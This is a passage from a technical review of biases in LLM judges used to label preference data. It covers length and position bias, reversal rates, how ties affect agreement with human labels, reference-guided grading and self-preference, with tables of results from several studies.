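Instead of relying on a prompt, a developer could subtract a fixed amount from the log-odds that the longer answer wins. Llama scored +0.44 on Soumik's padded pairs, which means that the longer answer wins 72% of the time if each tie counts as half a win for each side. Those odds are 72 to 28, or about 2.57 to 1. Subtracting 0.94 from the log-odds divides the odds by 2.57 and makes the two answers equally likely to win.

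The next table applies that penalty to all five judges, assuming for simplicity that each judge's odds are the same on every pair:

| Judge | Longer answer wins, before | Longer answer wins, after | Length score, before | Length score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 72% | 50% | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 48% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 39% | +0.24 | −0.22 |
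| GPT-4o | 48% | 26% | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 23% | −0.12 | −0.53 |

The penalty corrects the length bias in Llama and nearly corrects it in Gemini Pro, but it leaves Claude with a bias against length that is larger than Llama's original bias towards it. A developer who tuned the penalty on Llama and later switched to Claude would get labels biased against longer responses.

The penalty would make even Llama less accurate. The cut-down answers differ in length from the full ones by about the same ratio as the padded pairs, so the same penalty applies. Llama chose the full answer 88% of the time, and the penalty would reduce that to 74%. In this simple model, some of Llama's correct verdicts depended on its preference for longer answers, and removing that preference shows how weakly it responds to completeness itself.

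The right penalty can also vary from prompt to prompt for a single judge. Saito and colleagues argue that adjusting for length after the verdict is hard unless the developer knows how the judge's length preference behaves for that prompt. GPT-4o's style scores show a similar problem with formatting, since a markdown penalty that corrected its verdicts on factual questions would deepen its bias against markdown in creative writing. A length instruction gives the developer even less control, because nobody can set its strength in advance.

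### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and the value of longer answers

A regression can estimate the size of the correction from the judge's verdicts instead of fixing it beforehand. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with reference responses and the model receives a win rate. Dubois and colleagues (2024) introduced a length-controlled version. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), a regression predicts the judge's preferences with length as one of its terms, and the corrected win rate leaves that term out to estimate how often the model would win if length played no part.

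The correction made it harder for a model to raise its win rate by writing more. It also brought the results closer to the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. This closer match is better evidence than a lower length score alone because it compares the results with human judgments, although the voters may have their own preferences about length. The size of the correction comes from the data, so a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 need not receive a penalty that suits Llama.

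A better ranking of models does not guarantee better preference labels. A win rate averages over many prompts, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out, whereas training uses each label separately. The length term can also absorb real differences in quality. Suppose a judge has no length bias and the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. A regression without a separate measure of each response's quality will find that length predicts winning, and removing the length term will remove part of a correct judgement. Fitting the correction to human labels partly avoids this problem.

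Hu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection, which Borisov and colleagues also summarise. They divide a response's win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, roughly the amount of content that a reader could not predict from the context. They argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information, in which case a penalty on length is largely a penalty on information. Saito and colleagues make the compatible point that length should count when a judge assesses a response, unlike gender or race in fairness research, which should play no part in a decision.

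The experiments with padding show that extra information can't fully explain why judges prefer longer answers. Three judges preferred Soumik's longer answers even though these contained no new facts. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, adding empty clauses considerably raised an answer's chances of being preferred. Borisov and colleagues also cite Chiang and Lee (2024), who found that GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers to very simple problems even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right.

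But these experiments use text with unusually little information, while ordinary long responses contain both information and filler. The objection therefore applies most strongly to corrections estimated from ordinary responses, as in length-controlled AlpacaEval, and less to a penalty measured on pairs with the same content, which have no extra information to penalise.

Another option is to compare responses of similar length. Hu and colleagues do this in AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the reference response's length to that of the response under test. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* instead controlled the length of both candidates. Four models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. At first the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers then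 set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and returned it until it came within a tenth of the target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%, and the average length difference between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one.

Asking for a given length was not enough, since 7% to 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model. Drafts that missed it were usually too short, and repeated revision may have changed their content as well as their length. The study has no human labels, so nobody knows how many of the longer summaries' original wins were deserved.

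Matching the lengths of responses in preference data works whether the judge favors long or short responses, because little difference in length is left to reward. But the dataset then contains no examples in which extra length makes a response better, so a model trained on it can't learn from the labels when to write more. Verdicts on matched pairs are also closer, so position bias is more likely to decide them. This study's forced-choice reversal rates, as high as 53%, all come from summaries of matched length.

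## Reversed-order tests and agreement with human labels

When the order of two summaries of matched length was swapped, judges reversed as many as 53% of their forced choices. Most current judges reverse far fewer on ordinary pairs. The best rarely change their verdict, though weaker ones still often do, and the same judge can appear consistent on one task and badly biased on another. Even where position bias is large, swapping the order does not always bring a judge's labels closer to human labels.

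### Reversal rates of recent judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in every judge they tested, usually towards the first response. Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured it again in March and April 2026 for *Reliability without Validity*. They showed 17 judges each pair of responses in both orders. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. They also ran every comparison three to five times to see how often a verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. The "repeat" columns below give the share of runs that differed from the judge's own majority verdict.

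| Judge | MT-Bench: reversals | MT-Bench: repeat | JudgeBench: reversals | JudgeBench: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 3.9% | 16.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 6.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 5.7% | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 0.5% | 36.7% | 1.3% |
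| Mean of all 17 | 9.9% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 5.0% |

Either of two runs can depart from the majority verdict, so noise alone could cause reversals at up to about twice the rate at which single runs depart from it. That is enough to explain every reversal by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, but almost none of Qwen's. Qwen's verdict depends on the order of the responses in more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs, yet a developer who checked only consistency across repeated runs would choose it, because it repeats its verdicts more reliably than any other judge in the study.

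These results partly agree with *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which found no position bias in its 2026 judges. The strongest judges here have little or none, but GPT-5.4 and the smaller models still have some. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted most models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so the same models might reverse their verdicts less often in normal use.

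### Close pairs reverse more often

Llama 3.3-70B reversed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. One likely reason for the higher JudgeBench rate is that the model often can't identify the correct response, so its verdict depends more on position.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama series. On MT-Bench questions, the judges compared responses from 30 models with those of a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared ten models with a human baseline. The researchers repeated a sample of identical prompts three times and concluded that random variation did not explain the position bias of capable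 judges. Their regression analysis found that the length of the prompt and responses had little effect on the bias, while the gap in quality between the two responses had a strong effect. The favoured slot varied between tasks, even for the same judge.

They measured the gap between a model and its opponent as the distance of the model's win rate from 50%, counting a consistent win as 1 and a tie or reversal as ½. A model with 50 consistent wins, 10 losses and 20 reversals in 80 comparisons has a win rate of (50 + ½ × 20)/80, or 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

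This measure makes the finding partly circular, because a small gap leads to reversals and reversals also shrink the measured gap. If a judge reversed on all 80 comparisons, the win rate would be exactly 50% and the gap zero, however different the responses were. The direction of the finding is still believable because it follows from the log-odds model, in which a verdict reverses when position outweighs quality and taste together. JudgeBench also shows the same pattern for most judges, and its labels do not depend on the judges' verdicts.

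### The same judge on a different task

The appendix to *BayesJudge* has much higher figures for one of the judges in the table above. Three judges compared summaries of news articles in both orders, with ties allowed. The counts below leave out ties and verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
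| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The study sampled 1,000 pairs. Assuming every judge saw all of them, Haiku reversed its choice on about 80%, compared with 12% on MT-Bench. Noise cannot produce a rate above 50%, so most of these reversals must come from position bias. In the study, unlike in MT-Bench, both summaries in a pair describe the same article, and the prompt requires a single letter with no explanation. Either difference could have contributed to the higher rate, but nobody has tested them separately on Haiku.

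The position of the article in the prompt also affects which summary the judge prefers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* put the article before the two summaries in one condition and after them in the other. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary even when the article came first.

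This pattern does not always hold. The *BayesJudge* prompt also puts the article first, but all three of its judges leaned towards the second summary, which is further from the article. On a different set of questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29. A developer who measures a judge's position bias on one task and subtracts it on another could therefore make the bias worse. Swapping the order avoids this problem because it does not require an estimate of the bias.

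The summary study also compared pairs whose verdict reversed when the order was swapped with pairs whose verdict stayed the same. The summaries within a pair were almost equally similar in both groups, both in sentence structure and in meaning as measured by an embedding model. All the summaries were close in length and content, so the researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell two candidates apart. This result does not contradict the finding about the quality gap, because similarity is a poor measure of the difference in quality.

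### Why identical responses give a score near zero

In Soumik's test of position bias, all five judges scored between −0.04 and 0.04. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. But the test puts the same text in both slots, so the score measures whether judges can detect a duplicate and declare a tie, which is much easier than comparing two different answers of similar quality.

Order still affected the same judges' verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Under the swap-and-tie rule, the number of ties rose from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o, from 14 to 67 for Llama 3.3-70B, from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 17 to 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 98 to 131 for Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreements between the two orders account for the increase, so at least 8% to 17% of verdicts, depending on the judge, changed with the order, apart from a little random noise. Norman and colleagues found about the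 same on this benchmark. A judge with a score near zero on identical responses can therefore still reverse a substantial share of its verdicts on real pairs.

### Agreement before and after a swap

Soumik also tested whether swapping and other procedures bring judges closer to the benchmark labels. The rubric asks the judge to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before it gives a verdict. The reasoning-first and combined prompts are the same as in the length tests, and the combined one includes a swap. This table gives agreement with human labels on the 400 MT-Bench pairs:

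| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Swapping the response order raised agreement with human labels for all five judges, but only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The combined prompt did better, raising agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash, and both gains remained significant after the correction.

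The second benchmark, LLMBar, contains pairs in which one response is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. On 200 of these pairs, the results for swapping were the opposite:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
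| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping the response order lowered agreement with human labels for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The losses for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after the correction. The combined prompt was Llama's best procedure on MT-Bench but its worst on LLMBar.

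Reasoning first is the only procedure that never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Most of its gains are small enough to be due to chance, but Claude's 13-point gain on LLMBar is not. It requires only one call per pair. But it made GPT-4o and some other judges favour longer answers on the padded pairs, and this bias would not necessarily show up in agreement scores.

### How ties change the score

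Swapping gives different results on the two benchmarks largely because they treat ties differently. Soumik counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the label exactly, and 97 of the 400 MT-Bench labels, or 24%, are ties. Under the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 17 ties, so it could have matched at most 320 labels, or 80%. After the swap it returned 51 ties, which raised the maximum to 88.5%.

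Every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. The swap rule can only turn verdicts into ties, so it cannot raise agreement on LLMBar and may lower it. Its gains on MT-Bench must come from pairs that people also called ties. With the swap rule, Flash matched 31 labels that it had missed with the plain prompt and missed 12 that it had matched.

Declaring more ties does not always raise a judge's agreement with human labels, even on MT-Bench. Under the plain prompt, Claude declared 98 ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but many were on pairs that people had not labeled as ties, and its agreement was the lowest of the five judges.

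Claude agreed with human labels more often when it reasoned before giving a verdict, and ties cannot explain the improvement. People named a winner in 303 of the 400 pairs. Claude matched 232 labels under the plain prompt and 261 with reasoning first. Only 14 of its verdicts with reasoning were ties, so it must have chosen the human winner at least 247 times, or 82% of the 303 pairs. Under the plain prompt, it chose the human winner at most 232 times, or 77%.

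Soumik suggests that the combined prompt makes verdicts more consistent and so leaves fewer ties than swapping alone. Only Claude had fewer ties with the combined prompt, down from 131 to 50. GPT-4o had 83 with both procedures, and the other three judges had more with the combined prompt. The extra ties may have helped these three on MT-Bench for the same reason they would hurt them on LLMBar.

The treatment of ties also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Norman and colleagues report 84.3% agreement for Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, against Soumik's 58.0%. The prompts and samples differ, but Norman and colleagues also leave out every pair that people called a tie. They report Cohen's kappa as well, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

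κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Claude agrees with the human labels 84.3% of the time, but its kappa is 0.44. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third. At that chance rate, 84.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76, so chance explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from ties in the human labels, if kappa includes them and the percentage does not.

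### Pairs kept and accuracy on them

Direct preference optimisation needs a winner for each pair, so developers usually drop the ties. The effect of swapping on training data then depends on the share of pairs that remain and the accuracy of their labels. Neither benchmark score measures that effect.

We can estimate both from the LLMBar results. Suppose a judge always names a winner, is right on a share *a* of pairs when it sees each in one order, and reverses on a share *r*. A reversed verdict names each response once, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If the first order is the right one half the time, dropping the reversals removes r/2 right labels and r/2 wrong ones:

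accuracy on the kept pairs = (a − r/2) / (1 − r)

This is higher than *a* whenever the judge is right more than half the time. GPT-4o's agreement fell by 11.1 points, which should be r/2, so it reversed on about 22% of pairs. It was right on 62.3% of all pairs after the swap, which is about 80% of the 78% that remain. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

| Judge | Accuracy with one order | Pairs kept | Accuracy on kept pairs |
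|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 97% | 81% |

The table omits Claude because it declares many ties under the plain prompt, which breaks the first assumption. The other judges also declare a few ties, so these estimates are rough. Even so, swapping appears to improve the labels, contrary to what the benchmark scores suggested. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 11 points, but the labels that a developer would keep are about 7 points more accurate.

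On a dataset of 10,000 similar pairs, GPT-4o would produce 7,340 correct labels and 2,660 wrong ones if it judged each pair in one order. Judging each pair in both orders and dropping those whose verdict reversed would take twice as many calls and leave about 6,230 correct labels and 1,550 wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 4,680 in both cases. Dropping the reversals raises the share of correct labels but adds no information about which responses are better.

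Reasoning first would give 7,640 right labels and at most 2,360 wrong ones, since some of the misses may be ties. That is a surplus of at least 5,280 right labels. GPT-4o's gain from reasoning was small enough to be due to chance, so the exact surplus means little. But the comparison illustrates that a better prompt can correct a wrong label, which a swap can't do.

The 1,550 wrong labels that remain after the swap come from pairs where GPT-4o chose the worse response in both orders. On LLMBar, that response was often written to look attractive, so these errors are likely to be biased in the same direction, which makes them the most harmful ones in training.

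For MT-Bench, Soumik's tables give only a range for the accuracy of the labels kept after the swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a winner in 349 pairs after the swap and matched 273 human labels in total, but up to 51 of those matches could be ties. Between 64% and 78% of the labels it kept were therefore correct, compared with 62% to 66% under the plain prompt. The improvement could be large or close to zero, depending on how many of its ties matched human ties. Publishing accuracy on the kept pairs would show how large it was.

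### Letting the judge answer "equal"

The summary study tested whether adding an "equal" option to the prompt helps a judge that cannot tell two responses apart. The option increased disagreements between the two orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. The study counted a pair as a disagreement if the judge chose the same slot in both orders or answered "equal" in only one.

Letting a judge answer "equal" can increase disagreement between the two orders. With the article first in the prompt, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice on 27% of pairs when it had to pick a winner. When it could answer "equal", it reversed on 13%, but on another 26% it picked a winner in one order and answered "equal" in the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, also with the article first, disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, although it answered "equal" on just one of 1,200 pairs. The change in the prompt's wording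 apparently made it choose the first summary more often.

The "equal" option worked better when combined with a procedure called reflection. The judge first analyses each summary separately for consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without choosing a winner. It then compares the two summaries on each criterion, with the same written analyses available in both orders. Together, reflection and the "equal" option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations, compared with judging each criterion without either change.

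Most of the resulting agreement was on ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on 9% to 29%. For gpt-oss-120b, with the article first, disagreements between the two orders fell from 33% to 11% of comparisons, while consistent winners fell from 67% to 25%. Many of the new ties must therefore have replaced verdicts that did not depend on order. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether the summaries in those comparisons were equally good or the replaced verdicts were right. A developer building a preference dataset would discard the ties in either case.

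Reflection without the "equal" option kept a consistent winner on 37% to 73% of comparisons, so it may suit training data better. However, its effect on disagreement was less reliable, with decreases in five of the eight combinations and increases in three.

Verdicts that stay the same when the order of the summaries is reversed rarely contradict one another. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the overall comparisons, at most 1.7% of sets of three summaries with consistent winners contained a cycle. This does not show that the verdicts are right, because a judge that always picked the longest summary would also produce no cycles.

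### Training the judge on swapped pairs

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2025) object in *JudgeLM* that swapping the responses when judging leaves the judge itself as biased as before and makes the developer pay for two calls for each pair. They instead trained their own judge on data that included examples with the two responses swapped and the label changed to match. Norman and colleagues mention JudgeLM among specialised judges that show some promise of reducing position bias.

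The log-odds model shows why this should work. Suppose the better response has an advantage of m on the log-odds scale, and the judge adds s for the first slot. Its average training loss on the pair and its swapped copy is:

½[−log σ(m + s) − log σ(m − s)]

For any m, this loss is smallest when s = 0. With m = 1, it is 0.31 without position bias and 0.41 with s = 1. Favoring one slot lowers the loss on one copy but raises it by more on the other, so training pushes s towards zero. In the invented dataset used earlier to compare rules for handling order, a judge with s = 0 would label every pair with one call and get 75% right, the same result as averaging the log-odds over two calls.

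Like an ordinary swap, training on swapped pairs does not reduce length, style or family bias. If the training labels favour long responses, both copies teach the judge to favour them. JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's judgments, so it could inherit GPT-4's preferences. A label that GPT-4 chose because of position would also be wrong in both copies, although such errors should largely cancel out if the original order was random.

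*FairJudge* (2026) extends the idea beyond order. It uses direct preference optimisation to train a judge on preferred and rejected judgments of the same item, after the item has been changed in ways that do not affect its meaning. This teaches the judge to ignore superficial features if the developer knows which ones to vary. A further training stage rewards the judge when its scores for single responses agree with its choices between paired responses. This reward can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate, because a judge that overrates long responses in both formats would also receive it.

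The objection in *JudgeLM* is correct about the judge, but someone who needs a single preference dataset cares more about the labels. Swapping the order of the responses and dropping pairs whose verdict reverses can make those labels more accurate without any training, and it works with models whose weights are not public. Training makes more sense for a developer who controls the judge's weights and expects to label enough pairs to justify the training. That developer still needs human labels or known answers to check the result, because the reversal rate can fall either because the judge has learned to recognise quality or because it applies its other biases more consistently.

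## Tests with reference answers

Reference-guided grading gives the judge new information about the question, which a position swap does not. The developer obtains an answer to the prompt from a person, a stronger model, or the judge itself before it has seen either response. The developer then adds this answer to the judge prompt, labels it as the reference, and tells the judge to compare both responses with it before choosing one.

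### The mathematics-grading experiment

Zheng and colleagues tested reference answers in 2023 after noticing that GPT-4 misgraded elementary mathematics problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. They took ten mathematics questions, had GPT-4 compare answers from two small models in both orders, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

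GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgments with the plain prompt and in 6 with a reasoning-first prompt, where it had to solve the problem itself before grading. It failed in 3 with reference-guided grading, where it first wrote a solution in a separate call, without the two answers in the prompt, and then used that solution as the reference.

The reference answer contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't work out alone. It helped because, with the reasoning-first prompt, GPT-4 could see the two answers it was judging while it worked and often repeated their mistakes. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 failures could be chance, though the drop from 14 is harder to attribute to chance.

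### Who wrote the reference, and whether it is right

A judge's own solution can also be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for its mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3, but the reference contains a sign error, gives an area of zero and states that the three points lie on a line.

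The researchers corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts marked the responses as correct or incorrect. Language-model judges then graded the responses one at a time, using no reference, their own answer, or a human-written reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the analysts and four of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

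| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own | Human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The judges agreed with the analysts only slightly more than chance on questions the judges had answered incorrectly. Using the judges' own answers as references changed this agreement little, while human-written references raised kappa to at least 0.57. Human-written references also helped on questions the judges could answer.

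The judges' own references may have helped less here than in the 2023 experiment because these judges could already reason before grading and each verdict was the majority of five attempts. Krumdick and colleagues also tested pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. On these pairs, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with model-written references.

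The analysts saw the same human-written references as the judge when they marked the responses. An error in a reference could therefore have misled both and raised their agreement. Such errors are probably rare, since the team verified each finance answer at least twice.

### When the reference is wrong

The damage from a wrong reference depends on whether the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. Thirteen judges then graded answers that matched either the original reference or the replacement. A judge that follows the wrong reference will mark the true answer as incorrect.

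GPT-4o often didn't follow a reference answer that had been replaced with a wrong one. On science questions, its verdicts matched the original references 98.5% of the time, but matched randomly chosen wrong ones only 49.8% of the time and plausible wrong ones 77.1% of the time. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer that GPT-4o itself judged correct. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of replacement.

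Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a failure, since a reference may be more recent than the judge's knowledge. When labeling preference data, a judge that overrules references will sometimes keep a mistake out of the labels, but it will also reject correct references on questions where its own knowledge is wrong, which is where references are most useful. A judge like GPT-5, by contrast, will turn most mistakes in the references into wrong labels. If a response makes the same sign error as the triangle reference, such a judge will probably prefer it to the correct one. The experiment graded single answers, so it didn't measure how often this happens with pairs.

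### Knowledge and resemblance

Even a correct reference can bias a label, because the judge may favour the response that looks more like it. The log-odds model needs one more term for this. Let m be the pull towards X because its wording, length or layout is closer to the reference than Y's:

log-odds of choosing X = q + t + m + s, when X comes first

A correct reference helps the judge respond more strongly to q, the difference in quality. But m acts like an additional bias whose direction depends on who wrote the reference. Swapping the order of the responses does not remove its effect, and neither does using a panel of judges who all receive the same reference.

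*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that help separate the two effects. Eleven open models judged pairs from five human-labelled datasets, with and without references written by GPT-4o. The references raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%. Weaker judges tended to gain more. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

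Most of the gain depended on telling the judges how to use the reference. An older prompt with little guidance gave 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with the judge's own reference and 74.0% with one from GPT-4o. The new prompt instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Only the first instruction is purely about knowledge. The last could lead the judge to penalise a response for being longer than the reference, so a developer who uses this prompt should measure length bias again with the reference in place.

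The eleven judges still scored 77.7% with another prompt that asked only which response was more similar to the reference. For them, resemblance to a GPT-4o answer was a good guide to quality. It was less useful to GPT-4o itself, which scored 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with its own reference and the full instructions, and 84.6% when asked only about similarity. Its own answers gave it little new knowledge, so rewarding resemblance to them had few benefits to offset the drawbacks.

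Better references helped strong judges a little. An expert edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial part of LLMBar without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs out of 319. The researchers had chosen the 23 from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits were unlikely to lower its score. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose similarly, from 86.7% to 88.6%.

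References also raised agreement among the eleven judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of verdicts. This could be because the references gave the judges the same knowledge, because they pulled the judges towards GPT-4o's way of answering, or both.

### Prompts with many good answers

Resemblance to a reference answer is a poor measure of quality when good answers can differ widely. Krumdick and colleagues therefore left open-ended prompts, such as a request for a travel post about Hawaii, out of their benchmark. If the reference describes volcanoes, a judge may mark down an equally good post about food.

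*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this drawback on story endings, where the human-written reference was good but not the only good ending. The rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.24 without the reference to 0.18 with it. For a Llama 3.1-8B model trained as a judge, it fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

In a smaller example, a prompt asked which word group "happy" and "joyful" belong to. One response assigned only "happy" to emotions, and the other answered "Emotions". GPT-4's own reference answer was that the words are synonyms. As a judge, GPT-4 then criticised both responses for missing this and chose the first, although people preferred the second.

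RevisEval instead makes a reference from the two responses. It picks one at random and has a model improve it, using the other as a guide, and the improved text becomes the reference. In the example, this produced the single word "Emotions", and GPT-4 chose the second response. The table compares the methods when GPT-4 both writes the references and judges the responses. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions with human preferences.

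| Reference | MT-Bench: accuracy | Reversals | AlpacaFarm: accuracy | Reversals | LLMBar: accuracy | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 10.3% | 70.9% | 20.0% | 72.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 6.5% | 67.7% | 22.2% | 79.9% | 11.2% |
| Revised response | 83.0% | 5.9% | 72.9% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 7.9% |

Using GPT-4's own answers as references raised accuracy on LLMBar, where one response clearly follows the instruction better, but lowered it on AlpacaFarm. Using revised responses as references raised accuracy on all three datasets. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because a majority vote of three verdicts without references reached only 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9%.

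The lower reversal rates on MT-Bench and LLMBar are harder to interpret, because an answer's resemblance to the reference may influence the judge more than its position does. On LLMBar, the large rise in accuracy suggests that knowledge played a part. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4's own answers as references cut reversals by more than a third but barely changed accuracy.

A revised response also tends to resemble the response it came from. In the word-group example, the reference was identical to the winning response. Choosing at random which response to revise stops this resemblance from favouring one slot or one model across a dataset, but the resemblance can still decide the label on a particular pair. The reviser may also add its own style to every reference.

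A fixed reference therefore has no clear use for creative prompts, and a revised reference helps little. On story endings, GPT-4's correlation with human judgments was 0.25 with a revised reference and 0.24 without any reference. Requests for advice probably have the same problem when several recommendations would be reasonable.

### Effects on self-preference

References can increase self-preference when the judge writes them. A response from the judge's own model is likely to resemble the reference and may share its mistakes. Human-written references avoid this problem, and Krumdick and colleagues found that they reduced self-preference when judges graded correctness. This is consistent with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), which links part of apparent self-preference to questions that the judge itself answered wrongly.

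Human references had mixed effects on a more open task, image captioning. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each model captioned 4,500 images, then scored the captions of all 12 with and without human-written references. The researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were. A result above zero means that a judge rated its own captions higher than the other judges' scores would suggest.

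All 12 judges were above zero in both conditions. These eight changed substantially:

| Judge | Self-preference without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |

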